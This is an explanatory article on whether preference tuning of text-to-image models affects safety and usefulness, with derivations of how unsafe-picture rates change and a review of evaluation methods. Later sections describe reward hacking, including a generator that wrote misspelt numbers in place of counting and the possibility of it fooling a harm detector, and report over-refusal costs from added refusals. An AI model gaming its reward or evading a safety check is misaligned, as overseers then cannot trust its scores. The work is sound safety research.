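# Does training image generators on human preferences make their outputs safer and more useful?

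## Image generators, preference tuning and the question of safety

A text-to-image model generates a picture from a written request, called a prompt. People use models such as Stable Diffusion, Midjourney, Qwen-Image and the image generator in ChatGPT for marketing, design, teaching and amusement. Developers first train such a model on a very large collection of captioned pictures. Many then train it further on records of which pictures people prefer, so that it produces pictures people rate higher. This second step is called preference tuning. It does not necessarily make the pictures safer, because annotators can judge which of two pictures looks better without considering safety.

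### From noise to picture

Most current text-to-image models are diffusion models or belong to a closely related family, flow-matching models. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song et al., 2025) explains that the design starts with a process that gradually adds random noise to a picture until only noise remains. A neural network then learns to reverse this process. It receives a noisy picture and the noise level, and training adjusts it to estimate the original picture as accurately as possible.

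To generate a picture, the program starts from pure static, with no photograph underneath. The network estimates a clean picture, the program moves the static a small way towards that estimate, and the two steps repeat on the slightly less noisy result. In flow-matching models, according to *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (2026), each move is towards the average of all the clean images that could lie behind the current noisy one, given the prompt. At the start almost any picture is still possible, so the average is a blur and the first moves settle little more than the layout, while faces, cloth and fingers appear late in the process. Generation takes 40 steps in the setup that Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) describe in *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report*, an account of how Alibaba tuned a recent model.

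The prompt steers every one of those steps. A separate network, the text encoder, turns the words into numbers, and the numbers feed into the noise-removing network. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, the paper behind Stable Diffusion, did this through cross-attention, a mechanism by which each region of the emerging picture can draw on the words that bear on it. (They also removed the noise from a compressed version of the picture instead of from the pixels, which cut the computing cost a great deal.)

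The network's training data comes mostly from the web. Katirai, Garcia and colleagues (2023), in *Situating the social issues of image generation models*, describe how much larger these datasets have become. For the older MS-COCO collection, crowdworkers wrote captions for about 330,000 photographs. LAION-5B holds 5.85 billion pictures that a crawler gathered, each with its alt-text, the short description in a web page's code. That is too many for people to look through, so automatic filters select the pictures. The only filters Katirai and colleagues list for LAION-5B check the format and whether the text matches the picture.

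Training on such pairs rewards the model for coming close to the picture that originally went with the text. That target has no separate term for beauty, following the prompt in detail or decency, and models fall short on all three. Lamba, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling*, list wrong counts and colours, blurry or malformed pictures, and explicit or violent images that can appear even when the prompt did not ask for them. Some pictures are ugly because the web holds bad snapshots as well as magazine covers, and a model that imitates the whole range will produce some bad snapshots. How often a picture fails to match its prompt depends heavily on what the prompt asks for. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Text-to-Image Models using Human Feedback*, asked people to judge pictures from Stable Diffusion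 1.5. The judges accepted 70.4% of the pictures for prompts that named a colour, but only 34.4% for prompts that named a number of objects.

### One prompt through a product

When someone types "a nurse at work" into a commercial image service, the picture that comes back depends on the training data, the base model, preference tuning, a prompt filter and an output filter.

The training data determine what a nurse tends to look like in a generator's images. Developers can remove some material at this stage, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes safety classifiers that help keep explicit content out. Such classifiers should leave in ordinary photographs of nurses, most of whom are women. The base model, which is the generator before any preference tuning, learns from these data and reproduces whatever usually appeared with the word "nurse", such as scrubs, a ward, a woman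 and perhaps occasionally a fancy-dress costume.

Human preferences enter training only at the third stage. For Qwen-Image-2.0, annotators scored pictures on a five-point scale, and Xu and colleagues used such scores to train reward models, which are meant to predict how people would judge a picture made from a given prompt. One reward model rates how well the picture fits the prompt, another rates its aesthetics, and a third rates portraits for facial attractiveness and realistic skin and hair. A training algorithm then shifts the generator towards pictures that the reward models rate highly. A picture of a nurse will probably end up with a better-lit ward, the right number of fingers and a prettier face. Xu and colleagues describe no reward for harmlessness.

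A prompt filter checks the request before generation and refuses it if it breaks the provider's rules. An output filter checks the finished picture before the user sees it. Neither filter changes the generator. OpenAI uses both, and also screens pictures that users upload for editing. The request "a nurse at work" will pass the prompt filter, and nearly any picture of a clothed nurse will pass the output filter.

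A safe product therefore does not prove that the model inside it is safe. OpenAI tested the complete system around its Sunburst model with prompts designed to break its rules on sexual content. The system produced a safe picture for 10.4% of them, blocked 89.1%, and produced an unsafe picture that would have reached the user for 0.52%. OpenAI does not divide the blocked cases into requests stopped before generation and pictures stopped afterwards, so the generator's own rate of unsafe pictures on these prompts could be almost anywhere between 0.5% and 90%. This matters to anyone who runs an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters are public, at home, because they get the results of the first three stages but neither filter.

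### What counts as harm

Image generators sometimes produce harmful content, such as nudity or gore, from ordinary prompts that don't seek it. A prompt for a picture of a nurse, for example, may produce one who is half-dressed. This seems to be rare. *No Safe Dose* (Friedrich, Helff and colleagues, 2026) found unsafe content in about 1% of the pictures generated from ordinary prompts, and in a far larger share of those generated from prompts that sought it.

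Harm-seeking prompts raise a different difficulty. The picture that best fits a request for a sexualised or mutilated nurse is a harmful one, so any training that makes a generator follow such prompts more closely works against safety. The same training may well improve safety with ordinary prompts, because a picture with unwanted nudity also fails to give users what they asked for.

Representational harm is harm done by pictures that stereotype groups of people, sexualise them or leave them out. In *Beyond the Prompt*, Vandewiele, Synave and colleagues (2025) asked six open-weight models for portraits of nurses, using five wordings of the prompt, and sorted the results by hand. All 3,000 nurses were women. Five of the six models came from the top of a public leaderboard that ranks generators by users' votes, so popularity with users had evidently not prevented the stereotype. For other professions,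 the share of men and women changed with the adjective in the prompt. The model FLUX.1-dev made 67% of its surgeons men when asked for a "corporate" portrait and 5% when asked for a "beautiful" one.

How far 3,000 out of 3,000 misses the mark depends on the mark. Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, use two: an even split between men and women, and the actual workforce, in which 87% of registered nurses in the United States are women. A generator that drew 87 women in every hundred nurses would match the workforce and still fail the test of an even split. One that never draws a man fails both. Their own study covers 20 occupations and four generations of Stable Diffusion, and it shows that stereotypes do not simply fade as models improve. The share of men went from 77.0% to 77.3%, then up to 81.0%, and down to 70.1% in the newest model. Nor does the error always exaggerate the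 real pattern: 92% of American hair stylists are women, but only 31% of those that the SDXL model drew. (Software assigned the genders in this study, and one author checked just 50 of the 8,100 pictures, so its figures deserve less trust than hand-sorted ones.)

An output filter is poorly suited to catching this kind of bias, because each picture may be unobjectionable on its own. *Beyond the Prompt* and *Newer Is Not Fairer* both measure it across many pictures, and *Ethical-Lens* likewise defines bias as a statistical property of generated images, such as a set of pictures of doctors with far more men than women.

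The remaining kind is deceptive pictures of real people or events. These too can look innocent, and a picture of a named politician shaking hands does harm because viewers believe it is real. OpenAI warns that its newer model's greater realism could, without safeguards, make deepfakes more convincing. Users also value realism, and preference tuning tends to reward it, so improvements in quality also increase this risk.

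Katirai and colleagues also raise wider problems, including copyright, privacy and the energy used in training. Preference tuning changes how pictures look but does little to address most of these.

### What counts as useful

Usefulness here has four parts. The image should fit the prompt. It should have good quality, meaning that it looks good and has no errors such as malformed hands or garbled lettering. The user should have control, for example being able to change a portrait's background without changing the face. And the model should offer variety, so that ten requests for a nurse at work do not all return the same person.

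These parts can improve or worsen separately. Lee and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion to respect counts, colours and backgrounds, and the pictures fitted the prompt much better but had slightly worse image quality. Xu and colleagues report gains for Qwen-Image-2.0 on all five headings of a benchmark: quality, aesthetics, fit to the prompt, real-world fidelity and creative generation. The overall score rose from 55.23 to 57.84 out of 100, with the largest gain, 6.72 points, in creative generation. However, a benchmark that scores pictures one at a time cannot detect whether they all look alike, so scores could rise even if variety fell.

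Safety measures can also make image generators less useful. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) reports a comparison, on prompts from outside attackers, between the company's filters alone and filters plus refusals by the chat model. Adding refusals raised the share of cases free of rule-breaking output from 95.5% to 97.1%, but lowered the share in which the system avoided refusing a legitimate request from 94.1% to 85.6%. Training can cause a similar loss inside the generator, called over-suppression, by removing or distorting legitimate content. For example, a model that has unlearned blood may no longer be able to show a nurse dressing a wound.

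### From language models to images

Training on human preferences is older than good image generators. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) applied it to simulated robots and Atari games. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used rankings by about 40 contractors to turn the language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT. The contractors preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of a GPT-3 model more than a hundred times its size. In February 2023, Lee and colleagues applied the approach to image generators, using some 27,000 images that people had marked good or bad. They asked about counts, colours and backgrounds, but not about safety. Katirai and colleagues, writing the same year, still listed feedback training as something image models might adopt in future. Feedback training soon became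 routine for image models. *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (Liu, Shao and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Stable Diffusion 3, whose developers tuned it directly on pairs of preferred and rejected images. By 2026, Xu and colleagues were combining several reward models in one training run.

### Two claims

Results from InstructGPT are a reason for caution about whether such training improves safety. When the prompt told it to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that instruction the advantage disappeared, and when the prompt asked for toxic text, InstructGPT's output was much more toxic than GPT-3's. The training had made the model better at following instructions, including harmful ones. Ouyang and colleagues also found no improvement on bias.

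The claim that preference tuning makes generated images safer is best considered separately for two kinds of tuning. General-preference tuning relies on judgements of overall appeal, quality and fit to the prompt. Safety-preference tuning uses training pairs or scores that mark the harmless picture as the better one.

The argument for general-preference tuning is that people's tastes tend to favour safe pictures. Most people comparing two pictures of a nurse will presumably reject one with an unexplained wound or missing clothes, so ratings of appeal would carry some information about safety. But if a prompt asks for harmful content and annotators are told to reward pictures that match the prompt, following those instructions should lead them to choose the harmful picture. Ratings of attractiveness are also a doubtful guide to safety, since a sexualised nurse may score well.

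Safety-preference tuning does not have to rely on taste, because the labels explicitly mark which picture is harmless. It is unclear whether the effect extends to prompts and kinds of harm missing from the training pairs, and how much legitimate content the tuning removes along with the harmful content.

A developer can tune the same generator with the same algorithm for either ordinary taste or safety, changing only the labels. A drop in harmful pictures after training on safety pairs is evidence that suitable labels can change what the generator produces, but it does not show what training on ordinary taste would have done. Each claim therefore needs a separate comparison of one generator before and after tuning, on the same prompts and with the filters switched off.

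## How preference tuning works and what theory predicts for safety

Preference tuning makes a generator more likely to produce some pictures and less likely to produce others. For an idealised version of the training, a short calculation gives the size of this shift and its effect on the unsafe rate, the share of generated pictures that a judge labels harmful. The result depends on how differently the training scores safe and unsafe pictures and how strongly it keeps the generator close to its starting point, both of which vary by method.

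### From choices to scores

Annotators usually see two pictures made from the same prompt and pick one. To turn such choices into scores, most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952. Let c be the prompt, x_w the picture the annotator chose (the winner) and x_l the other one (the loser). The reward r(x, c) is a number that stands for how much people like picture x as an answer to prompt c. The model assumes that

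P(x_w beats x_l) = σ(r(x_w, c) − r(x_l, c)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Two pictures with equal rewards each win half the time. A picture whose reward is higher by 1 wins 73% of comparisons, and one whose reward is higher by 2 wins 88%. To find r, a developer trains a network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) describes this procedure for text, and the same procedure works for pictures.

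The predicted preference between two pictures depends only on the difference between their rewards. Adding 10 to the reward of every picture for a prompt changes no prediction, so the scale has no point below which a picture is unacceptable. If both pictures in a pair are gory, one is still preferred, and training raises its reward.

Harm affects the reward only to the extent that it influenced annotators' choices. If annotators pick the unsafe picture in 57% of pairs that are otherwise evenly matched, the fitted reward scores unsafe pictures about 0.3 higher than safe ones. If they pick it in only 12% of those pairs, the reward scores unsafe pictures about 2 lower.

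### Denoising as a series of decisions

A reward model scores finished pictures, but a diffusion model makes each picture in dozens of steps. It is impractical to compute the probability that the model will produce a particular picture, because that would mean adding up every sequence of steps that could lead to it. Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* by treating each noise-removal step as a separate decision. Their method is called denoising diffusion policy optimisation (DDPO).

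Write x_T for the starting static, x_t for the noisy picture with t steps to go, x_0 for the finished picture and θ for the network's parameters. At each step the program has the prompt, the step number and x_t, and it must choose a slightly cleaner picture, x_{t−1}. It draws that picture from a bell curve whose centre the network supplies. The probability of a single step, p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t, c), is therefore easy to calculate. The reward arrives once, after the last step. Training moves the parameters in the direction

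average of r(x_0, c) × Σ_t ∇_θ log p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t, c),

where the average runs over freshly generated pictures and ∇_θ log p_θ is the change in parameters that would most increase the probability of a step. Black and colleagues first rescaled the rewards for each prompt to an average of zero. Steps that led to above-average pictures become more probable, and steps that led to below-average ones become less so. Every step gets the same share of the credit or blame. If a picture of a nurse scores badly because the uniform is missing, the training also discourages the early steps that laid out the ward.

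DDPO only needs a reward that is a number. Black and colleagues used the size of the compressed image file as one reward and the score from an aesthetics predictor, trained on 176,000 human ratings, as another. They tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 using the names of 45 common animals as prompts. Training on the aesthetics score turned naturalistic pictures into artistic drawings, and the effect carried over to animals outside the list and, more weakly, to household objects. So tuning on one set of harmless prompts can also change the pictures for prompts outside that set.

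Nothing in DDPO's objective keeps the tuned generator close to the base model. Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *DPOK*, added a penalty for leaving it. They used the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. With p_ref for the base model, it is the average of log(p_θ(x|c) / p_ref(x|c)) over pictures from the tuned model, and it is zero only if the two models are identical. The goal becomes to maximise

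average reward − β × KL(p_θ ‖ p_ref),

where β sets the price of moving away. Since the probability of a finished picture is out of reach, Fan and colleagues add up the divergences of the individual steps instead. They proved that this sum is never smaller than the divergence between the finished pictures, so the penalty they apply is at least as strict as the one in the formula.

Fan and colleagues also compared this approach with Lee and colleagues' older method, which trains the generator to imitate a fixed set of its own pictures, giving more weight to the good ones. Imitation can only favour pictures that the base model already makes. DPOK and DDPO generate new pictures in every round, and Fan and colleagues say these can fall well outside the base model's usual range. This is helpful if the reward is still accurate for those pictures, but harmful otherwise.

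### Following the gradient of the reward

DDPO and DPOK work by trial and error because a score alone does not show what would have raised it. But many reward models are neural networks, so a program can calculate how the score would change with each pixel and, through the pixels, with each parameter of the generator. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) introduced DRaFT, which generates a picture, scores it, and carries the gradient of the score back through the sampling steps to the parameters.

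Tracing the gradient back through all 50 steps takes a lot of computation and can make the gradient grow uncontrollably. Tracing it through only the last K steps worked better, and K = 1 used computation most efficiently. The variant DRaFT-LV repeatedly adds fresh noise to the finished picture and removes it, then sums the gradients from these repeats to make the gradient estimate less erratic. DRaFT was more than 200 times faster than DDPO on the aesthetics predictor that Black and colleagues used.

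DRaFT maximises the average reward with no KL penalty. Its animal pictures improved at first, but training then collapsed to very similar, high-scoring images. Clark and colleagues keep the changes from tuning in a small separate set of weights. Scaling these weights down weakens the tuning, giving a generator part of the way between the base model and the tuned one.

### Comparing pictures within a group

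Most recent work compares several pictures made from one prompt, using a method from language models called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). In *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, Liu, He and Li (2026) count more than 200 papers since mid-2025 that build on Flow-GRPO, the first version of GRPO for flow-matching models.

A flow-matching model normally produces the same picture every time it starts from the same static, which leaves little to explore. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, inject some random noise at each step and correct the step's direction to compensate, so that the spread of pictures at each noise level stays the same. The program then makes a group of pictures for one prompt, and a reward model scores them. Picture i, with reward r_i, gets the advantage

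A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Suppose four pictures of "a nurse at work" score 1, 2, 3 and 6. The mean is 3 and the standard deviation is 1.87, so the advantages are −1.07, −0.53, 0 and +1.60. Training makes the steps behind the fourth picture more probable and those behind the first two less probable. A cap limits how much an update can gain from changing the probability of any step, which keeps updates small. If the fourth picture scored 6 for its light and colour but also shows the nurse half-dressed, training makes half-dressed nurses more probable too.

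Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the rewards, so rewards of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6 give the same four advantages as rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 6. A difference that people would barely notice can therefore change the generator as much as an obvious one.

Comparing pictures within a group also limits what the model can learn about harm. If the base model makes an unsafe picture 4% of the time, only 15% of groups of four contain at least one. In the other 85%, all the pictures are safe, so their scores give no direct information about how the reward treats unsafe ones.

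Xue, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *DanceGRPO*, use the same advantage formula but start every picture in a group from the same noise. They leave out the KL penalty by default because it made little difference in their runs. When they use several reward models, they calculate an advantage for each and add them up. Liu, He and Li describe a weighted version of this sum that could include aesthetics, fit to the prompt and safety. A developer could use such a sum to add a safety score to an otherwise ordinary training run.

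### The distribution that the penalty leads to

With a KL penalty, the best possible result has an exact formula. Let p be any candidate distribution of pictures for a prompt c, and write E_p for the average over pictures drawn from p. The quantity to maximise is

E_p[ r(x, c) − β log( p(x|c) / p_ref(x|c) ) ].

Taking −β outside the average and moving the reward into the logarithm gives

−β E_p[ log( p(x|c) / ( p_ref(x|c) exp(r(x, c)/β) ) ) ].

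The denominator is not yet a probability distribution, because it does not add up to 1 over all pictures. Call its sum Z(c) and divide by it:

p*(x|c) = p_ref(x|c) exp(r(x, c)/β) / Z(c).

The quantity to maximise is now −β KL(p ‖ p*) + β log Z(c). The second term does not depend on p. The first is never positive, and it reaches zero only when p equals p*. So p* is the optimum, or, without the constant,

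p*(x|c) ∝ p_ref(x|c) exp(r(x, c)/β).

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) rewrites the objective in the same way, and *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) credits the result to Korbak and colleagues (2022). Ideal training multiplies each picture's probability under the base model by a factor that grows exponentially with the picture's reward. A very large β leaves the base model as it was. As β approaches zero, nearly all the probability moves to the top-scoring pictures.

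### Training without a reward model

The formula for p* also works backwards. Solving it for the reward gives

r(x, c) = β log( p*(x|c) / p_ref(x|c) ) + β log Z(c).

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), or DPO, puts this expression into the Bradley-Terry model. Both pictures in a pair share a prompt, so the awkward term Z(c) cancels. What remains is a loss that a developer can minimise on the recorded choices themselves, with no separate reward model:

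−log σ( β log( p_θ(x_w|c) / p_ref(x_w|c) ) − β log( p_θ(x_l|c) / p_ref(x_l|c) ) ).

DPO was made for language models. Its image version, Diffusion-DPO, again has to replace the probability of a finished picture with something computable. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-SDPO*, write the result out. Add some known noise ε to the winner and let the network estimate that noise. The squared difference between the estimate and ε is the denoising error. Let d_w be half the tuned model's error on the winner minus half the base model's error on it, and let d_l be the same quantity for the loser. The loss is

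−log σ( −β (d_w − d_l) ).

The loss falls when the tuned model improves on the base model more for the winner than for the loser. Because it depends only on this difference, it can also fall when the model gets worse at both pictures. Take β = 1 and suppose training raises the winner's error relative to the base model, d_w, from 0 to 0.1 and the loser's, d_l, from 0 to 0.4. The loss drops from 0.69 to 0.55 even though both errors have grown. Fu and colleagues observed this pattern when tuning Stable Diffusion 1.5: the gap between the errors widened while both errors grew and the pictures deteriorated. Their remedy reduces the loser's influence on an update whenever that update would otherwise make the model worse at the winner.

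The same arithmetic applies to safety pairs, in which the harmless picture is the winner. Training can lower its loss by making the model worse at producing both pictures, as long as it gets worse at the unsafe one by more. This would be one cause of over-suppression.

A closely related method, D3PO, applies each preference between finished pictures to every step that produced them. Yang, Tao and colleagues (2023) chose this approach in *Using Human Feedback to Fine-tune Diffusion Models without Any Reward Model* because training on all the steps at once would need more than 100 gigabytes of graphics memory. They list making pictures safer among the method's uses.

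Diffusion-KTO does without pairs altogether. Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility*, train on single pictures with a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. For each one, training maximises

U( w × ( β log( p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t, c) / p_ref(x_{t−1} | x_t, c) ) − Q ) ),

where w is +1 for a picture people liked and −1 for one they did not. Q is a reference point that reflects how far the tuned model has already moved on unrelated pictures. U is an S-shaped curve, so a picture that has already moved far past the reference point adds little more. The idea comes from Kahneman and Tversky's work on how people judge gains and losses against a reference point.

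Single labels suit harm well, since a moderator can flag a picture without comparing it to another. But the source of the labels matters. Li and colleagues derived theirs from Pick-a-Pic, a public collection of pairwise choices. They counted a picture as liked if it had won at least one comparison and as disliked otherwise, which gave 237,530 liked pictures and 690,538 disliked ones. Under this rule, a gory picture that once beat an even worse one counts as liked, while a decent but dull picture that always lost counts as disliked.

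### The odds of an unsafe picture

The formula for p* leads directly to a prediction about safety. Take a single prompt and sort all possible pictures into safe and unsafe. Suppose for now that every unsafe picture has a reward exactly Δ higher than every safe one. (If unsafe pictures score lower, Δ is negative.) The optimum multiplies the probability of every unsafe picture by the same factor, and that factor is exp(Δ/β) times the one for safe pictures. Therefore

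odds of unsafe after tuning = exp(Δ/β) × odds of unsafe before,

where the odds are the unsafe rate divided by the safe rate.

If the base model produces unsafe pictures 4% of the time, the odds of an unsafe picture are 0.04/0.96, or 0.0417. With Δ/β = 0.3, tuning multiplies these odds by 1.35 to give 0.0562, an unsafe rate of 5.3%. Halving β doubles the weight of the reward, which raises Δ/β to 0.6 and the rate to 7.1%. If the labels instead penalise harm and Δ/β = −2, tuning multiplies the original odds by 0.135 and the rate falls to 0.6%. At β = 1, the gaps of 0.3 and −2 match the annotators described earlier, who picked the unsafe picture in 57% and 12% of pairs. The 57% preference is too small to notice in a handful of comparisons, but it raises the unsafe rate by a third.

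The unsafe rate falls only if the reward scores harmful pictures lower than harmless ones. If it scores them equally, so that Δ is zero, tuning can substantially change lighting, hands and composition while leaving the unsafe rate unchanged at 4%. More tuning on the same reward does not help, because lowering β only strengthens any bias the reward already has toward harmful or harmless pictures.

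A finite reward also never removes harm entirely. The factor exp(Δ/β) can be tiny but not zero, so any picture the base model could produce remains possible. Reducing unsafe pictures from 4% of outputs to one in 10,000 requires Δ/β of about −6. At β = 1, that corresponds to annotators choosing the unsafe picture in about one of every 400 pairs. By contrast, removing harmful material from the training data changes p_ref itself.

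The sign of Δ can change with the prompt. A reward for matching the prompt should penalize nudity the prompt didn't ask for, but favor a harmful image when the prompt asks for one. The table adds two such cases to those above. All its numbers are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Prompt and reward | Unsafe rate before | Δ/β | Unsafe rate at the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt, slight lean towards unsafe pictures | 4% | 0.3 | 5.3% |
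| The same, with β halved | 4% | 0.6 | 7.1% |
| Ordinary prompt, harm marked down | 4% | −2 | 0.6% |
| Harm-seeking prompt, reward for fit | 40% | 1.5 | 75% |
| The same, with harm also marked down by 2β | 40% | −0.5 | 29% |

In the last row, the penalty works against the reward for matching the prompt, and 29% of the pictures are still unsafe. The same penalty cut the unsafe rate on an ordinary prompt to about a seventh of what it was. InstructGPT's extra toxicity on prompts that asked for toxic text is consistent with the fourth row.

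The derivation applies to any feature that a picture either has or lacks, not just harmful ones, so over-suppression can occur even if the training works perfectly. Suppose a reward model scores pictures with any blood 2β lower, and the base model shows some blood in 30% of its pictures of a nurse dressing a wound. After tuning, the share falls to 5.5%. Tuning can strengthen stereotypes in the same way. If men make up 5% of the nurses in a model's pictures and the reward for those pictures is just β lower, their share falls to 1.9%.

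### Where the calculation breaks down

Real rewards vary within each class, and the variation matters. In general, the factor on the odds is the average of exp(r/β) over the base model's unsafe pictures, divided by the same average over its safe ones. Because the exponential gives great weight to high scores, the best-looking unsafe pictures count for more than typical ones. Say the rewards in each class follow a bell curve, with standard deviation s_U for unsafe pictures and s_S for safe ones, and let Δ now be the gap between the two averages. The factor becomes

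exp( Δ/β + (s_U² − s_S²) / (2β²) ).

With β = 1, Δ = −0.1, s_U = 1 and s_S = 0.5, this comes to 1.32. Tuning raises the rate of unsafe pictures from 4% to 5.2%, even though the reward model scores them lower on average. A lower average score for harmful pictures is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it seems, and tests of reward models should also check the top of the score range.

Training also stops short of the optimum. Developers run a limited number of updates, and some choose the stopping point by eye. Black and colleagues, for example, picked the last version before the pictures began to deteriorate. Several methods have no KL penalty, so their optimum would be a generator that makes only the highest-scoring picture, and what they produce depends on when developers stop training. Group-relative methods divide rewards by each group's standard deviation, so the effective β differs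 from prompt to prompt.

A training run can finish and still miss p*. *Adjoint Matching* (2024) shows that the obvious way of adding a KL penalty to a diffusion or flow-matching model gives a biased result. Training cannot change the distribution of the starting static, so it reweights the pictures that can grow from a given piece of static, whereas the formula calls for reweighting all the pictures that fit the prompt. The paper fixes this by tuning with so much noise added during generation that the finished picture no longer depends on its starting static. *Improved techniques for fine-tuning flow models via adjoint matching* (2026) confirms that this noise schedule is enough to recover the formula, but in practice it has to cut the schedule off near the start of generation and take smaller steps.

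Researchers still take p* as the target but disagree about how to reach it. *Weighted Adjoint Matching* (2026) penalizes changes heavily early in generation, when the image's composition forms, and lightly later, when the details do. Under this scheme, a reward would presumably have less effect on harm that depends on the composition than on harm in the details.

DPO's derivation treats the tuned model as the optimum p*. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) argues that DPO matches the two-stage method of training a reward model and then using reinforcement learning only under certain conditions. DPO's loss also covers only the pictures in the training pairs, so if none of the pairs involves gore, the loss doesn't directly constrain how much gore the tuned model produces.

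The calculation is for one prompt, but a published unsafe rate is an average over many, so it also depends on which prompts are tested. Suppose tuning cuts the rate on ordinary prompts from 1% to 0.6% and raises it on harm-seeking prompts from 40% to 75%. If one test prompt in a thousand is harm-seeking, the overall rate falls from 1.0% to 0.7%. If one in ten is, the rate rises from 4.9% to 8.0%. Someone who reported only one of these results could honestly call the same tuning a success or a failure, depending on the test set.

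### Reward over-optimisation

The remaining problem is that r is only a proxy for human judgement. A reward model learns from a limited set of pictures and predicts people's judgements well only for pictures similar to those. Tuning pushes the generator towards pictures with the highest scores, and some of these will score highly because the reward model is wrong about them. Past some point, the score keeps rising while the quality it is supposed to measure falls. Researchers call this reward over-optimisation, or reward hacking.

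Black and colleagues trained an image generator on prompts that named a number of animals. A vision-language model described each picture, and a program compared the description with the prompt. The generator learned to write something like the number into the picture instead of learning to count. One result had "sixx ttutttas" above eight turtles. Rewarding large image files went even worse, and the generator ended up producing pure noise.

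Rewards built on human preferences produce less absurd failures. Xue and colleagues found that tuning on one popular preference model, HPS-v2.1, produced unnatural, "oily" pictures. For the FLUX model, the preference score rose from 0.304 to 0.372, while the score on GenEval, a test of whether the right objects appear in the right number, colour and place, fell from 0.659 to 0.561. Adding a second reward for the match between picture and text raised GenEval to 0.687, but the preference score then improved less. The effect of a reward model can also depend on the generator, since the preference reward alone improved GenEval on the older Stable Diffusion 1.4.

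The KL penalty is the usual defence against reward hacking, but the evidence on it conflicts. Black and colleagues left it out, citing language-model research suggesting that it may do no more than stopping training early. The Flow-GRPO experiments suggest that it does help. Liu and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on the GenEval tasks with and without the penalty, and accuracy rose from 63% to 95% either way. A separate image-quality score fell from 4.07 to 2.77 without the penalty, but only to 4.01 with it, though the run with the penalty took longer to reach the same reward. When they tuned on a human-preference score instead, dropping the penalty left image quality intact, but the model then produced almost identical pictures from different starting noise. They acknowledge that their quality measures overlap with that preference score, so they could have missed some loss of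 quality. Reward hacking also still occurred on some prompts even with the penalty.

The Flow-GRPO comparison is the stronger evidence because it varies the KL penalty and holds the task fixed. However, this does not make the penalty a safety measure. The penalty keeps the generator close to the base model, even where the base model produces harmful images. It therefore limits both the damage from a reward that favours harmful images and the benefit from a reward that penalises them.

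Over-optimisation is a particular worry when the reward is itself a harm detector. A generator could get a high safety score by making harmless pictures, by leaving people out of its pictures, or by making harmful pictures of a kind the detector misses, much as the misspelt number was accepted as a correct count. The training score would rise in all three cases, so researchers need a judge that was not used in training to tell them apart.

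## How harm and usefulness are measured

### The comparison that would show an effect

The cleanest test of preference tuning compares a model before and after tuning, using the same prompts and seeds. (A seed is a number that determines the random static from which the model starts an image.) Testers turn off the prompt and output filters, because otherwise the results would describe the whole product, not just the model. The results should list the unsafe rates for ordinary and harm-seeking prompts separately, since tuning can lower one and raise the other.

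When the base and tuned models use the same prompts and seeds, each picture from one has a counterpart from the other, so a researcher can count how many pairs went from safe to unsafe and how many went the other way. If 50 pairs changed in each direction, the two unsafe rates would be equal even though tuning had changed the safety rating of 100 pictures. Several seeds per prompt are better than one, because the same prompt can give a safe picture with one seed and an unsafe picture with another. Friedrich and colleagues ran 256 prompts, most of them harm-seeking, with 16 seeds each. About 57% of the prompts never gave an unsafe picture, 2% gave one with every seed, and the other 40% gave one with only some seeds.

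Their study varied the training data, not preference tuning, but its design is a good model. They trained the same generator repeatedly with the same settings and changed only the training pictures, of which between 0% and 9.6% were unsafe. Each version then received 1,000 ordinary prompts and 9,000 harm-seeking ones. Between the cleanest and the most contaminated data, the unsafe rate on harm-seeking prompts rose from 18.3% to 29.2%, while on ordinary prompts it stayed near 1%. The pooled figures, 16.6% and 26.4%, would have hidden the fact that ordinary prompts showed no effect. Repeating the training with a second seed changed the final rates by no more than 0.4 points. (A larger table of seed combinations suggests more variation, but its first row and first column are identical, which looks like a copying error.)

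A thousand ordinary prompts is still a small sample for such a rare event. If the true rate is 1%, the standard error is about 0.3 points, so a measured rate of 0.7% or 1.3% would not be unusual. A study with unmatched seeds would need roughly 7,800 pictures from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 1.0% to 0.6%.

### Where the prompts come from

*Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2022) introduced I2P ("inappropriate image prompts"), a set of prompts that safety studies still use. The researchers searched Lexica, a website that stores Stable Diffusion pictures with their prompts, for 26 keywords under seven headings: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity. They kept the prompts for the top 250 pictures per keyword, which left 4,703 after they removed duplicates. When they made ten pictures per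 prompt with Stable Diffusion 1.4, their automated checks flagged 39% of the pictures.

Few I2P prompts openly ask for harm, and a text classifier rated only 1.5% of them toxic. They count as harm-seeking because researchers selected them for the pictures they led to, but many of the people who wrote them may have wanted something else. A model that follows prompts more closely could therefore do better on I2P but worse on explicit requests for gore.

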